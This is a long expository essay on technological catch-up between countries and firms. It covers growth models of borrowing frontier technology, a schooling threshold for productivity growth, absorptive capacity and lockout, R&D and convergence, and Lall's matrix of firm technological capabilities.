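In each industry, an entrepreneur tries to introduce frontier technology. If she succeeds, the industry jumps straight to the frontier, and if she fails, it stays where it was. Her chance of success depends on her skill relative to the difficulty of the technology. The difficulty rises with F, because more advanced technology is more complex. Her skill rises with L, because she learned from teachers and in workplaces that use local technology. Her chance of success is therefore proportional to L/F, the follower's technology level as a share of the frontier level.

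A wide gap has two opposite effects in this model. Each success brings a bigger jump, which is Gerschenkron's advantage, but successes come less often. Suppose that the share of industries that succeed each year is 4 per cent multiplied by a. At half the frontier's productivity, 2 per cent of industries succeed and each doubles its productivity, so the economy grows by 2 per cent. At a quarter, only 1 per cent succeed but each quadruples its productivity, and growth is 3 per cent. At a tenth, 0.4 per cent succeed, each gains 900 per cent, and growth is 3.6 per cent. These are the growth rates of the logistic rule with c = 0.04. (Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes work in discrete periods and allow for the frontier moving during each one, which adds a small correction.)

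In their version, c rises with education, but also with the incentive to save, subsidies for innovation, and any advantage of geography or government that makes the economy productive. A country whose c is below the frontier's growth rate keeps falling further behind, but it continues to grow at a rate that approaches c. This fits the recent record of poor countries better than complete stagnation would. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes cite figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison in which Africa's income per head rose by 60 per cent between 1950 and 1998. That is about 1 per cent a year, too slow to keep up with the richest countries.

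Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes use the model to explain why incomes diverged so widely after the early nineteenth century. In Maddison's figures, the richest group of countries had 3 times the income per head of the poorest in 1820 and 19 times in 1998. They attribute this divergence to the arrival of modern research and development (R&D), which they treat as a new and more productive way of innovating that only sufficiently skilled countries can use. Other countries continue with "implementation", the practical adaptation of technology close to the production line. Countries then divide into a group that does R&D, a group that grows equally fast at a lower level of income, and a group that falls further behind.

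In Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes's model, the skill needed to start R&D rises with the frontier, so a country may have only a limited time to qualify. After that, copying the leaders' policies and institutions no longer gets it into the top group. In 2000 the growth theorist Robert Lucas instead regarded the divergence as temporary, because countries begin modern growth at different dates and each can join once it adopts suitable policies. Maddison's income ratios cannot be used to decide between these views, because Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes built their model to reproduce that history. A better test would be a country that adopted the leaders' policies very late, but poor countries seldom change their policies without other changes at the same time.

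### Adding the follower's own inventions

A follower also invents things, and the balance between borrowing and invention shifts as it catches up. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, put both into one equation:

g_L = μ_n(γ − 1) + μ_m(1/a − 1)

Here μ_n and μ_m are the intensities of innovation and imitation, and γ is the factor by which an innovation multiplies productivity. Both intensities depend on research effort, so imitation, like innovation, is an investment. If innovation adds 1 point of growth a year and μ_m is 0.02, a follower at a quarter of the frontier's productivity gets 6 of its 7 points of growth from imitation. At four fifths of the frontier's productivity, it gets only half a point out of 1.5 from imitation.

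The equation also makes it easier to see how the earlier models differ. If μ_m stays constant as the gap widens, the second term is the Nelson–Phelps rule. If μ_m falls in proportion to a, the term becomes the logistic rule. If it falls faster, as it does at large gaps in Verspagen's model, borrowing adds less and less to growth. Aghion and Jaravel say that which way μ_m moves depends on whether the advantages or the disadvantages of backwardness are stronger.

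Their equation implies that policies for invention should matter more near the frontier. They cite a study by Aghion and other colleagues that compared American states. Spending on research education did more for growth in states close to California's productivity, while spending on two-year colleges did more in states further behind. Nearly 40 per cent of the total effect came from skilled people moving to more advanced states. Because the states belong to one country, differences in law and language cannot explain much of the result. But even the least productive American state is much closer to the frontier than the countries for which the Nelson–Phelps and logistic rules disagree most.

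### Social capability and the risk of circular reasoning

Outside formal models, economists often define what a follower needs more broadly. The American economic historian Moses Abramovitz wrote in 1986 that backward countries could grow faster than advanced ones, provided their "social capabilities" were developed enough for them to exploit the leaders' technology. The term covers more than schooling. Wamae, following him, lists education and infrastructure among the determinants of δ. In 1994 Abramovitz attributed western Europe's postwar catch-up with the United States partly to improved social capabilities and partly to technology that had become better suited to European conditions.

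The social capability condition is sensible, and it repairs the weakest part of Gerschenkron's theory by allowing for countries where backwardness brought no benefit. But it can easily become circular, like the defence that India must still have had obstacles to clear because it grew slowly. If historians conclude that France had enough social capability in 1950 because it then grew quickly, and that Bolivia lacked it because it did not, they have only restated how the two countries grew.

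The parameters in the equations are open to the same criticism. South Korea's c of 0.07 fits its growth from 1960 to 1995 because it was calculated from that growth, and calling it "learning capability" adds nothing to the explanation. To test whether capability speeds catch-up, economists need to measure it before the growth happens, using a measure that could be high in a country that then fails to catch up.

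### The schooling threshold

Benhabib and Spiegel studied 84 countries, comparing the average years of schooling among people over 25 in 1960 with the growth of total factor productivity over the next 35 years. They used the United States, which had the highest productivity, as the frontier.

They tested which rule fits the data better by using an equation with an adjustable exponent, s. The equation becomes the Nelson–Phelps rule when s is −1 and the logistic rule when s is 1, and a country can fall behind for ever only if s is above zero. Their two main estimates of s were 2.3 and 3.2. Both are more than two standard errors from −1, which is fairly good evidence against the Nelson–Phelps rule. The evidence that s exceeds zero is weaker. It is significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level, and it disappeared when they used average schooling over the whole period instead of schooling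 in 1960.

Benhabib and Spiegel calculated from their preferred version of the model that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to match American productivity growth. Other versions of the model put the threshold between 1.29 and 2.75 years. Of the 27 countries below 1.78 years, 22 did grow more slowly than the United States. A later version of the paper reported the same result (Benhabib and Spiegel 2003).

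The draft contrasts this with the whole sample, in which it says that 49 of the 84 countries grew faster than the United States. Its own list of growth rates shows only 32. Using the list, the comparison looks like this:

| Average schooling in 1960 | Slower productivity growth than the US | Faster |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.78 years (27 countries) | 22 | 5 |
| Above 1.78 years (56 countries) | 29 | 27 |

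Very low schooling still looks like a serious handicap, since fewer than one in five countries with it grew faster than the United States. But only about half of the countries above the threshold did, so passing it was a much weaker sign of catch-up than the draft suggests.

One likely reason is that the preferred equation underestimates American growth. For a country very far behind, predicted growth is 0.0116 times the natural logarithm of years of schooling. At the threshold of 1.78 years, where this equals predicted American growth, both are 0.67 per cent a year. The United States actually grew by 1.53 per cent a year. With the same coefficients, a country that far behind would have needed about 3.7 years of schooling to match that.

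The logarithm also causes problems at low levels of schooling. It is negative below one year, so the equation predicts falling productivity in the 12 countries with the least schooling. Productivity fell in five of them and rose in seven. Pakistan, with 0.63 years of schooling, grew faster than the United States.

The other four exceptions were Botswana, Indonesia, Syria and India. Botswana had 1.46 years of schooling, and its productivity grew 1.7 percentage points a year faster than America's. By contrast, Mozambique, with 0.26 years, fell behind by 3.1 points a year, but it also had a long civil war. Benhabib and Spiegel did not present the count of 22 out of 27 as a formal test, and it could not be one, because they had estimated the threshold from the same growth rates.

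By 1995 the estimated threshold had risen to 1.95 years, because Americans had more schooling and the frontier was expected to move faster. Only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. Benhabib and Spiegel concluded that most of the world was not in a permanent productivity trap, though a country also has to attract capital for its income to catch up.

### What years of schooling leave out

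That conclusion depends on a year of school adding roughly the same amount of skill everywhere. *Human Capital, the Structure of Production, and Growth* points out that the usual indicators often miss differences in the quality of education between countries. *Specifying Human Capital*, a Kiel Institute working paper, adds that each additional year of school may add less than the one before. Its quality-adjusted measure of human capital can account for about half of the worldwide differences in levels of economic development. A government can meet a target of 1.95 years of schooling even if its pupils learn very little.

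Benhabib and Spiegel (1994) found that schooling did badly as an ordinary input to production but helped to explain productivity growth, as Nelson and Phelps would have expected. Yet average schooling figures contain large errors, partly because statisticians often derive them from enrolment counts. Changes in these figures may mostly reflect the errors, so a weak result for schooling as an input does not prove that it has no role as one.

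Schooling is also correlated with health, geography and trade policy. When Benhabib and Spiegel added life expectancy, tropical climate, openness to trade and similar variables, the catch-up term remained robust, but the separate effect of schooling weakened and was often no longer statistically significant. Life expectancy may itself reflect investment in people, so adding it could hide some of the effect of education. It is equally possible that part of the apparent effect of schooling was due to health or openness.

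Even if skills set the speed of catch-up, more schooling may not be the best way to raise that speed. Stokey built a growth model in which a country either catches up or stagnates at a minimal level of technology. In a version with realistic parameter values, policies that brought in foreign technology accelerated growth much more than subsidies for human capital did.

A national average also leaves out who has the knowledge and what it is about. Baotou and Tangshan had the same national figure for average schooling at a time when one made good steel and the other made scrap.

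## How a firm's prior knowledge limits what it can use

Explaining why two steelworks in one country got such different results from the same furnace requires examining the firms themselves. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on prior related knowledge, which is what the firm already knows that is relevant to the new information. This knowledge can be as basic as a shared language or as advanced as familiarity with the latest research in a field.

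Firms acquire much of their absorptive capacity as a by-product of other work. A firm that does its own R&D is better able to use other people's results, and a firm that manufactures can see how a new method would fit its production line. Some firms also invest in absorptive capacity directly, for example by sending staff on advanced technical courses.

### How people build on what they know

Cohen and Levinthal took their premise from psychologists who think that memory works by association. People store a new idea by linking it to ideas they already have, so someone who knows more about a subject finds it easier to remember new facts about it and use them later. Without that background, a person can memorise a statement and still be unable to use it.

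A 1984 study by the psychologist John Anderson and two colleagues compared how students learned the programming language LISP. Some already knew another language, Pascal, and the rest had never programmed. The Pascal students learned LISP much more effectively, partly because they understood various programming concepts better. LISP and Pascal look very different, so memorised Pascal commands could not have helped much.

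Psychologists disagree about why earlier learning speeds up later learning. Some think people learn how to learn. William Estes suggested instead that experienced learners may have less left to learn. Cohen and Levinthal did not need to choose between these explanations, because prior knowledge matters in both. The difference is important for a latecomer, though. If people learn how to learn, a country with long experience of textiles might find it easier to master chemicals. If they only have less left to learn, the experience helps only as far as the two industries overlap.

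A learner needs more than brief exposure to the basics. Harry Harlow studied how practice on one kind of problem helps with the next, and concluded that little carries over if the learner stops before mastering the first kind. Cohen and Levinthal therefore treated intensity of effort as a requirement separate from prior knowledge, and a later study used both to analyse the Korean carmaker Hyundai.

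They also thought that a learner needs two kinds of prior knowledge. Some must be very close to the new knowledge for the learner to follow it. Some must be more varied, because nobody can be sure which field the next useful idea will come from. A steelmaker who knows only blast furnaces can follow a paper on blast furnaces, but he may not see why cheap oxygen matters to him.

### From one learner to a whole firm

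A firm can employ many capable people and still absorb little, because the person who comes across a new idea is often not the one who could use it. Some firms rely on gatekeepers, who follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal saw two limits to this. The colleagues need enough background to understand the explanations. And when technology is changing quickly and unpredictably, a single gatekeeper cannot know which part of the firm could use each development, so it is better for many employees to have outside contacts.

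Colleagues who share a specialised language can communicate quickly, but they may lose touch with people who do not speak it. In the extreme case, they reject ideas for coming from outside, which managers call the not-invented-here syndrome. In a 1982 study of 50 R&D project groups, Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen found that groups whose members had been together longer communicated less with other groups and with people outside the organisation. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that a shared language might be the reason, though long-serving teams could also have become complacent or needed less advice.

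A firm's employees need to share enough knowledge to understand one another, but differ enough in what they know to recognise unfamiliar ideas. Cohen and Levinthal thought that Japanese companies achieved both by moving their R&D staff into marketing and manufacturing, often for several years. An engineer who has spent that long on the factory floor can communicate easily with the people there and brings back knowledge that his laboratory colleagues lack.

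A firm that learns by doing gets better at what it already does, but it learns little about anything new and may forget other things it once knew. Practice can therefore help a latecomer reach normal yield while leaving it less prepared for the next technology.

### Why money buys only part of it

A firm that lacks knowledge can try to hire people who have it, pay consultants or buy another company. Cohen and Levinthal thought these methods had limited value when the firm needs to combine the new knowledge with its other activities. To use a complex technology, a firm needs people who know both the technology and the firm: its needs, its procedures, what its other departments can do and whom it deals with outside. Much of this knowledge about the firm is tacit, and newcomers can acquire it only by working there. Cohen and Levinthal cite a 1982 study by Denis Lee and Thomas Allen, which found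 that new technical staff took a considerable time to integrate, especially if they worked on products and processes.

The telephone company AT&T gave a similar reason for keeping Bell Labs in-house. One of its managers, Victor Vyssotsky, argued in 1977 that useful research for the telephone system had to come from people who understood both the state of the art and the system's problems.

Outside experts can still be useful, despite the problems of integration and delay. For decades after the Soviet specialists went home, the Chinese steel plants they had trained kept increasing their lead over the plants that had received only machines. The local crews must have kept much of what they learned and built on it. A firm that hires experts to do a job without having its own staff work beside them would have less to build on when they leave.

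### How a firm gets locked out

Absorptive capacity is cumulative, because what a firm learns this year makes it easier to learn more next year. That knowledge also helps the firm judge which new developments will matter, and therefore how much to invest in understanding them. Cohen and Levinthal concluded that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may face what they called lockout, in which it never absorbs new knowledge from that field, however valuable the knowledge becomes.

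The cost of catching up can keep a firm out of a field even if it judges the opportunity correctly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a field produces a new generation of technology every year, and each generation costs $1 million to learn for a firm that understands the one before. The sixth generation makes possible a product worth $5 million. A firm that has kept up needs to spend only another $1 million, so it enters. A firm that dropped out at the start would have to spend $6 million to learn all six generations, so it sensibly stays out. Entering would take $6 million in total for either firm, but the first has already spent $5 million and cannot recover it.

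If the product is worth $8 million, the second firm should return. But nobody there has followed the field, and if its managers guess that the product is worth only $4 million, they will stay out. They may also miss news that would correct their guess, because a firm needs some absorptive capacity to judge how much that capacity is worth.

The example assumes that a firm has to learn every generation in turn. Gerschenkron's latecomer goes straight to the newest machine. If the sixth generation requires knowledge of only the fifth, returning costs $2 million and lockout largely disappears. The theory therefore applies best to fields where new knowledge depends heavily on old knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal quote the political economist Robert Reich, who feared in 1987 that Monsanto could never return to a type of silicon manufacturing it had left, because each generation of the technology built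 on the last. Reich was making a prediction about a recent decision, so his example illustrates the theory but doesn't confirm it.

Experience can also lose its value when technology changes. When electronics replaced electromechanical parts in calculators, some established makers left the industry. Much of their knowledge concerned the old parts. Such a change can shut out an incumbent while helping a latecomer catch up faster, provided the latecomer has relevant knowledge from elsewhere, in this case of electronics.

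A firm's ambitions can reinforce the effect of its prior knowledge. Firms with little expertise tend to look for new technology only when profits or market share disappoint them, and because they rarely look, they gain little expertise. Firms with more expertise, such as Cohen and Levinthal's examples of Hewlett-Packard and Sony, notice opportunities and pursue them even when business is good. Both habits can last a long time, though Cohen and Levinthal added that firms that rarely look might not survive in an industry such as semiconductors.

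### A model in which research has two uses

Economists usually treat R&D as a way to produce new knowledge. In *Innovation and Learning*, Cohen and Levinthal (1989) assumed that it also helps a firm to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. In their model, a firm's addition to its knowledge, z, comes from its own research, M, and from the fraction f of outside knowledge that it can absorb:

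z = M + f(M, b) × (θR + T)

A firm can learn from the share θ of its rivals' research R that leaks out, and from knowledge T that comes from outside the industry. The fraction f of this knowledge that it absorbs rises with its own research and falls with b, the difficulty of learning. A firm that does no research may still absorb something if learning is easy.

How hard it is for a firm to learn from outside knowledge depends on the knowledge and the field. Cohen and Levinthal expected learning to be harder if the knowledge is complex, if nobody has written it down, or if its producers did not have the firm's needs in mind. A supplier's instructions for a machine, unlike a physics paper, are written for the people who will run the machine. Learning also takes more research in fields that advance quickly or where each finding builds on earlier ones.

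A simple formula shows how this works. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data:

f = 1 − b·exp(−M)

A firm that does no research absorbs a fraction 1 − b of the outside knowledge, and this fraction approaches 1 as its research increases. The table compares an easy field, where b is 0.2, with a hard one, where b is 0.9, using 10 units of outside knowledge in both cases.

| Own research, M | Fraction absorbed, easy field | Fraction absorbed, hard field | New knowledge, easy field | New knowledge, hard field |
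|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 93% | 67% | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 97% | 88% | 11.7 | 10.8 |

The first unit of research adds 2.3 units of knowledge in the easy field and 6.7 in the hard one. In both fields the firm discovers only one of these units itself and absorbs the rest from outside. Research is therefore more valuable to the firm in the hard field, even though the firm ends up knowing less there.

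In the 1989 model, when research results leak, each firm has more to learn from, so its own research adds more to its knowledge. If outside knowledge in the hard field doubles to 20 units, the first unit of research adds 12.4 units of knowledge instead of 6.7. This effect works against the one economists had long emphasized, that firms do less research when competitors can use the results without paying. Whether firms do more or less research in total depends on how difficult learning is and how much each firm loses when its rivals improve. The same reasoning helps to explain why some companies pay for basic research that anyone can read, since doing it prepares them to use other people's discoveries quickly.

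In *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, Leahy and Neary (2007) question Cohen and Levinthal's assumption that an extra unit of research helps more when learning is harder. This is plausible up to a point, but more research cannot help if the outside knowledge is impossible to absorb. The illustrative formula has the same fault, since a firm with two units of research absorbs 86 per cent of outside knowledge even at the maximum difficulty, b = 1. In a more realistic model, research would help most at intermediate levels of difficulty and little where learning is effortless or hopeless. A latecomer that knows far too little to understand the outside knowledge might then gain very little from a small laboratory.

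The other doubtful assumption is that a firm absorbs the same fraction of outside knowledge however much there is. On this assumption, a firm whose research allows it to absorb half of ten new findings can also absorb half of ten thousand. Leahy and Neary compare this with a formula by Morton Kamien and Israel Zang, in which the fraction falls unless the firm's own research keeps pace with outside knowledge. If difficulty is set at 0.5, doubling rivals' research gives the firm only 41 per cent more usable knowledge unless it also does more research itself. A follower with a fixed R&D budget would therefore absorb a falling share of frontier research as that research expanded.

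### What American firms spent on research

To test the model, Cohen and Levinthal used data on 1,719 business units belonging to 318 firms in 151 lines of American manufacturing. The Federal Trade Commission had collected each unit's sales and R&D spending for 1975 to 1977. In a separate survey, R&D managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each of eleven sciences was to technical progress in their line of business. They also answered questions about suppliers, customers, universities and government laboratories as sources of knowledge.

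Neither source measured how hard scientific knowledge was to learn, so the authors assumed that basic sciences, such as physics and chemistry, are harder for firms to use than applied ones, such as metallurgy, because basic scientists are less concerned with industrial needs. If R&D helps firms learn, firms that depend on a basic science should spend more on R&D than firms that depend equally on an applied one.

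Cohen and Levinthal estimated one effect for all the basic sciences and another for all the applied ones. An extra point of relevance for a basic science was associated with R&D spending that was higher by 0.19 per cent of sales. For an applied science, it was associated with spending that was lower by 0.08 per cent of sales. Computer science was an exception among the applied sciences, with an effect as large as that of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal attributed this to its rapid progress, which is consistent with their theory, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result.

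The other sources of knowledge also ranked as predicted. Knowledge from universities had the largest effect on R&D, followed by that from government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, though not all the differences between successive sources were statistically significant.

Better protection of inventions raised R&D more in industries that relied on applied science than in those that relied on basic science, as the model predicts if leaked knowledge is more useful where learning is hard. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on R&D where more knowledge leaked, although this result was just short of significant with one of the statistical methods.

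This evidence about absorptive capacity is indirect. The regressions explain what firms spent on R&D, but do not measure whether a business unit learned anything from outside or how long it took. They show at most that firms behaved as if research would help them learn. Alternatively, managers may rate physics as highly relevant in industries where each discovery greatly improves the product, and firms in those industries would spend heavily on R&D even if learning were easy. The data also do not test lockout, because the model is static and the spending figures cover only three years.

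### Whether research speeds catch-up between countries

During the Second World War, Britain gave the United States the plans for its jet engine, and the Americans took ten months to redraw them to fit their own practice. Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2000), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, use this episode to show that adopting a technology takes work even when its owner willingly hands over complete drawings. They then ask whether industries that do more R&D catch up faster, a question more relevant to a latecomer than how much firms choose to spend on R&D.

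They compared manufacturing industries in 12 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies, from 1970 to 1992. In each industry and year, the frontier was the country with the highest total factor productivity. They adjusted this measure for hours worked and workers' skills. Their preferred estimate, with a as the follower's share of frontier productivity and R/Y as R&D spending divided by the industry's value added, was

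g_L = 0.12 g_F + (0.068 + 1.02 R/Y) ln(1/a) + 0.42 R/Y

plus terms for each year and for lasting differences between industries and countries. R&D enters this equation twice. The last term measures its effect on growth whatever the gap, which they interpret as the follower's own innovation. The term in brackets is the speed at which the follower closes the gap, which rises with R&D if research also helps the industry to use technology from elsewhere.

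The table shows how much annual productivity growth rises, in percentage points, when an industry increases its R&D by 1 per cent of value added.

| Share of frontier productivity | Through own innovation | Through catch-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.13 |

When productivity is half the frontier's, most of the benefit of R&D comes from learning from others. Studies that use only American data would miss nearly all of the benefit from learning, because the United States was usually the frontier and had little to learn. The published version, Griffith, Redding and van Reenen (2004), also reports that R&D was important for both innovation and catch-up.

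The effect on catch-up remained significant with other measures of productivity and when the countries at the frontier were left out. Errors in measured productivity could have produced false convergence, since an industry whose productivity is recorded as too low one year will seem to grow fast the next. To guard against this, a simpler version without R&D was re-estimated using the gap from a year earlier to predict the current one. The speed of convergence hardly changed.

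By these estimates, an industry with no R&D still closes about 7 per cent of the gap each year, compared with 12 per cent for one that spends 5 per cent of its value added on R&D. R&D therefore speeds up catch-up but is not essential to it. When the model also includes the effect of the share of the population with higher education on the speed of catch-up, the rate without R&D falls from 7 per cent to about 3 and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Catch-up without R&D may therefore depend on educated workers. The effect of R&D becomes somewhat smaller but remains significant. Imports from the frontier country have only a weak effect.

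Cohen and Levinthal argued that prior knowledge helps a firm use new knowledge only if the two are related, so research in chemicals should do little to help a country's paper mills. As a check, Griffith and colleagues added economy-wide R&D to their equation. An industry's own R&D still had a statistically significant effect on catch-up, while economy-wide R&D did not. This fits the theory, but the economy-wide estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been as large as that of the industry's own R&D.

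The study provides little evidence about very poor countries, because even in 1971 average productivity across the countries was at least 54 per cent of the frontier in every industry. Its equation also assumes that R&D always does more for catch-up as the gap widens, so it could not have detected a threshold like the one Benhabib and Spiegel looked for in national schooling. In a 1998 study cited by Leahy and Neary, Magnus Blomström and Ari Kokko found that local firms learned most from foreign-owned firms when the technological gap between them was smallest. The two findings are compatible if research helps an industry more when it has more to learn, but firms that are far behind usually do little research and lack the background knowledge to start.

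### Understanding a technology and using it

Cohen and Levinthal's definition covers recognising, assimilating and applying knowledge, but their model combines all three in a single fraction. Shaker Zahra and Gerard George separated them in a 2002 revision, which, as van den Bosch and colleagues describe it, divides absorptive capacity into acquisition, assimilation, transformation and exploitation. Zahra and George grouped the first two as potential capacity, because a firm that has acquired and understood outside knowledge could use it. The other two make up realised capacity, which covers combining the new knowledge with what the firm already has and putting the result to work.

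The firm that understands more of a new technology may not be the first to catch up. Suppose that one firm understands 80 per cent of the technology but can put only a quarter of what it understands into practice, while another understands 40 per cent and can use three quarters of that. The first firm then uses 20 per cent of the technology and the second uses 30 per cent. More research would mainly help the first firm understand things it could not yet use, so its money might be better spent on the production line.

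Northvolt, which had a large research centre and a struggling factory, may have been a firm of this kind, but its failure had several other possible causes.

Zahra and George also disagreed with Cohen and Levinthal's 1989 model about what happens when knowledge leaks to rivals. They expected firms to acquire less outside knowledge where rivals can easily copy the resulting products, because there is less to gain from using it. In the 1989 model, leaks could lead firms to do more research to learn from one another. Cohen and Levinthal's results for chemicals and electrical equipment favour their model, but those results concern R&D spending rather than the amount of knowledge a firm takes in.

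### Learning from a particular teacher

In the 1989 model, how hard a firm finds a technology to learn depends on the knowledge involved, not on whom the firm learns from. Peter Lane and Michael Lubatkin proposed in 1998 that absorptive capacity depends on the pair of firms involved, a "student" and a "teacher". They expected a student to learn most from a teacher with similar basic knowledge but different specialised knowledge. The student could not understand the teacher if they had no knowledge in common, and would have nothing to learn if their knowledge were identical.

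They thought the two firms should also have similar organisation and pay policies, which they used to indicate how each firm handles knowledge. The firms also needed a similar "dominant logic", a general idea of which commercial goals their knowledge should serve. A student firm that works through written procedures may learn little from a teacher firm that settles everything in conversation, even if their engineers have the same training.

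If Lane and Lubatkin are right, a latecomer's catch-up speed depends on which firm it learns from, and the most advanced company in the world may not be the best teacher. A firm a few years behind the frontier, with equipment and problems more like the latecomer's own, might teach it faster. But the latecomer would then have further to go after learning everything that firm knows. Even a well-matched teacher can be hard to learn from. The Soviet specialists at the Chinese steelworks came from a similar kind of economy, but the language barrier still slowed them down.

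### What R&D spending can and cannot measure

Few researchers have measured prior related knowledge directly. Many have instead used R&D spending as a share of sales, because firms and governments already record it. Van den Bosch and colleagues give several examples of this and observe that the number of publications on absorptive capacity has grown faster than knowledge about it.

R&D spending can mislead as a measure of absorptive capacity because Cohen and Levinthal expected it to rise with the difficulty of learning. In the earlier illustration, a firm with two units of research in the hard field absorbs 88 per cent of outside knowledge, while a firm with one unit in the easy field absorbs 93 per cent. Ranking the two firms by R&D would put them in the wrong order. The measure is safer within a single industry, where difficulty varies less, but even there R&D also produces inventions,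 so if firms that spend more on it perform better, their own discoveries could be the reason.

R&D spending also doesn't measure knowledge gained in other ways. Cohen and Levinthal themselves said that manufacturing experience builds absorptive capacity, and about a quarter of the firms in their sample had done no R&D in at least one of the three years. Many latecomers have no research department. A measure based on research budgets would score them all at zero, although the Chinese steel plants show how much their ability to use the same equipment can differ.

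In the original theory, absorptive capacity is an ability in a particular field, but researchers have also tended to treat it as a single quantity that a firm has more or less of. A carmaker may be very good at using new ideas about engines but unable to use those about microelectronics, and Cohen and Levinthal expected carmakers to need separate research for each new field that cars came to depend on. A carmaker's average ability across fields would predict little about how quickly it could learn to make a particular component.

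Treating absorptive capacity as a single quantity makes surprising results hard to interpret. In a 2001 study of computer modem makers, Gregory Stock and colleagues measured it by R&D as a share of sales. New product development improved as this share rose, up to a point, then got worse. The firms might have taken in too many outside ideas, concentrated on research that did not suit their products, or spent more because their projects were already in trouble. R&D figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

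A better test would record what a firm's employees know about a specific technology before they receive it, how they share that knowledge, and who will teach them. It would then measure how long the firm takes to reach normal yield. This would be much more expensive than looking up a research budget, and researchers would have to decide in advance which knowledge counts as related. If they decide only after seeing which firms succeeded, prior related knowledge explains no more than social capability did.

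## Learning to run, adapt and build plants

Economists who studied individual factories in Latin America and Asia could judge what a firm knew by what its staff were able to do, a more direct measure than its research budget. Sanjaya Lall, an Oxford economist, set out the lessons of this work in *Industry and Development* (1993), a journal of UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industry. He argued against the idea that technology sits on an international shelf, from which a firm in a poor country picks the technique that best suits local wages and the local cost of capital, and soon runs it as well as anyone else.

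Lall wrote that firms everywhere differ in how efficiently they run a given technology, and that in developing countries the differences are usually wider and the average is lower. He explained this with an idea from the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, that a firm knows a good deal about the technology it uses, less about similar ones and very little about the rest. A firm that spins coarse yarn can probably work out how to spin slightly finer yarn, but it would have little idea how to run a dye works, even if it bought the equipment.

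### The tasks behind a working factory

In *Technological Capabilities and Industrialization* (1992), Lall presented a matrix of the skills a manufacturer may need. Investment capabilities are the skills needed to plan, build, equip and staff a plant. Production capabilities are those needed to run it and improve both the process and the product. Linkage capabilities let the firm exchange information and technology with suppliers, consultants and research institutes. Within each group, Lall ranked tasks by difficulty. People learn the easiest from experience, harder ones require a search for information, and the hardest require research. The table gives one task for each cell he filled in.

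| Function | Basic (experience) | Intermediate (search) | Advanced (research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment: preparing the project | Choose a site | Negotiate a technology contract | – |
| Investment: carrying it out | Put up the equipment | Do the detailed engineering | Design the equipment |
| Production: process | Carry out preventive maintenance | Get more from a machine than its rated output | Invent a process |
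| Production: product | Make small changes for the local market | Improve quality | Invent a product |
| Production: organising the work | Schedule jobs and control stocks | Monitor productivity | – |
| Linkages | Buy from local suppliers | Pass technology on to suppliers | Build complete plants for others |

The United Nations University's *Firm-level technological capabilities (FTC)*, which reproduces the matrix, notes that a firm can buy many of these services from contractors, but it has to keep a core of skills in-house. A firm that cannot choose its own equipment, maintain it, control quality, cut costs or find reliable suppliers is unlikely to survive in an open market. The core also has to grow as the firm takes on harder work.

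Lall did not think every firm had to move through the matrix from left to right, and he accepted that it can be hard to tell in advance whether a task is simple or complex. The matrix also lists what a firm does but not how well it does it, so it would not show that Baotou ran its blast furnace well and Tangshan did not.

Even so, a list of tasks is a better starting point for measurement than an R&D budget. In *Government policy, firm-level capabilities, and knowledge linkages*, Figueiredo adapted Lall's scheme to the electronics and motorcycle factories of northern Brazil and rated each firm by the hardest tasks it could do without help at different dates. A factory with no research department can still get a high score. The score doesn't depend on profits or growth, so it also avoids the circular reasoning that weakened the concept of social capability.

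### Why a complete plant brings only capacity

Martin Bell and Keith Pavitt, who studied how firms in developing countries accumulate technology, distinguished production capacity from technological capability. Production capacity is what a firm needs to keep making its current goods with its current methods, including machines and people who can operate them. Technological capability is what it needs to generate and manage change. Lall defined technological capability more broadly, to include the skill of running a plant.

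A firm that orders a turnkey plant, which a contractor designs, builds and hands over ready to run, gets production capacity. The contractor chooses the process, sizes the equipment and deals with faults during start-up. If the plant's ore supply changes ten years later, the operators cannot tell which settings they can safely alter, because they do not know why the contractor chose them. The firm has to call the contractor back or put up with more waste.

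Lall therefore thought that local engineers should help design and build a plant, even if foreigners led the work. They would understand the technology better and later run and improve it more efficiently. They could also make the project cheaper, since a firm with some engineering skill can specify which parts of a technology package it needs and buy only those. In Lall's matrix, supplying a turnkey plant is one of the most advanced tasks, though a firm with almost no engineers can buy one.

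The Chinese steelworks fit this distinction fairly well. Plants with Soviet training were more likely to adopt the next process, and those with only machines were not. But the trained plants differed from the others in what their crews had learned, not in whether local engineers had helped design the furnaces, so this comparison doesn't test Lall's advice directly.

Foreign ownership can have a similar effect to a turnkey contract. Lall regarded foreign direct investment as an efficient way to bring in the results of innovation but a poor way to bring in the ability to innovate, because the parent company can keep its research at home. He suggested that a country might need to restrict such investment at some stages of its development to build up its own technological base, as Japan had done. This is risky, because a country that shuts out foreign firms too early also loses their working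 methods. In *Managing Technological Development*, a survey of the newly industrialising countries, Dahlman, Ross-Larson and Westphal (1987) concluded that some of these countries had pursued self-sufficiency too hard and that their productivity had suffered as a result. They recommended combining foreign and local technology, and developing local skills in the areas where these could become more efficient.

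### What to learn first

Dahlman and colleagues also argued that governments paid too much attention to inventing products and processes, which is peripheral to successful industrialisation. In their view, a country mainly needs the ability to produce efficiently and to invest well, which means choosing and building the right plants. Firms then use what they have learned from running and building plants to adapt and improve the technology.

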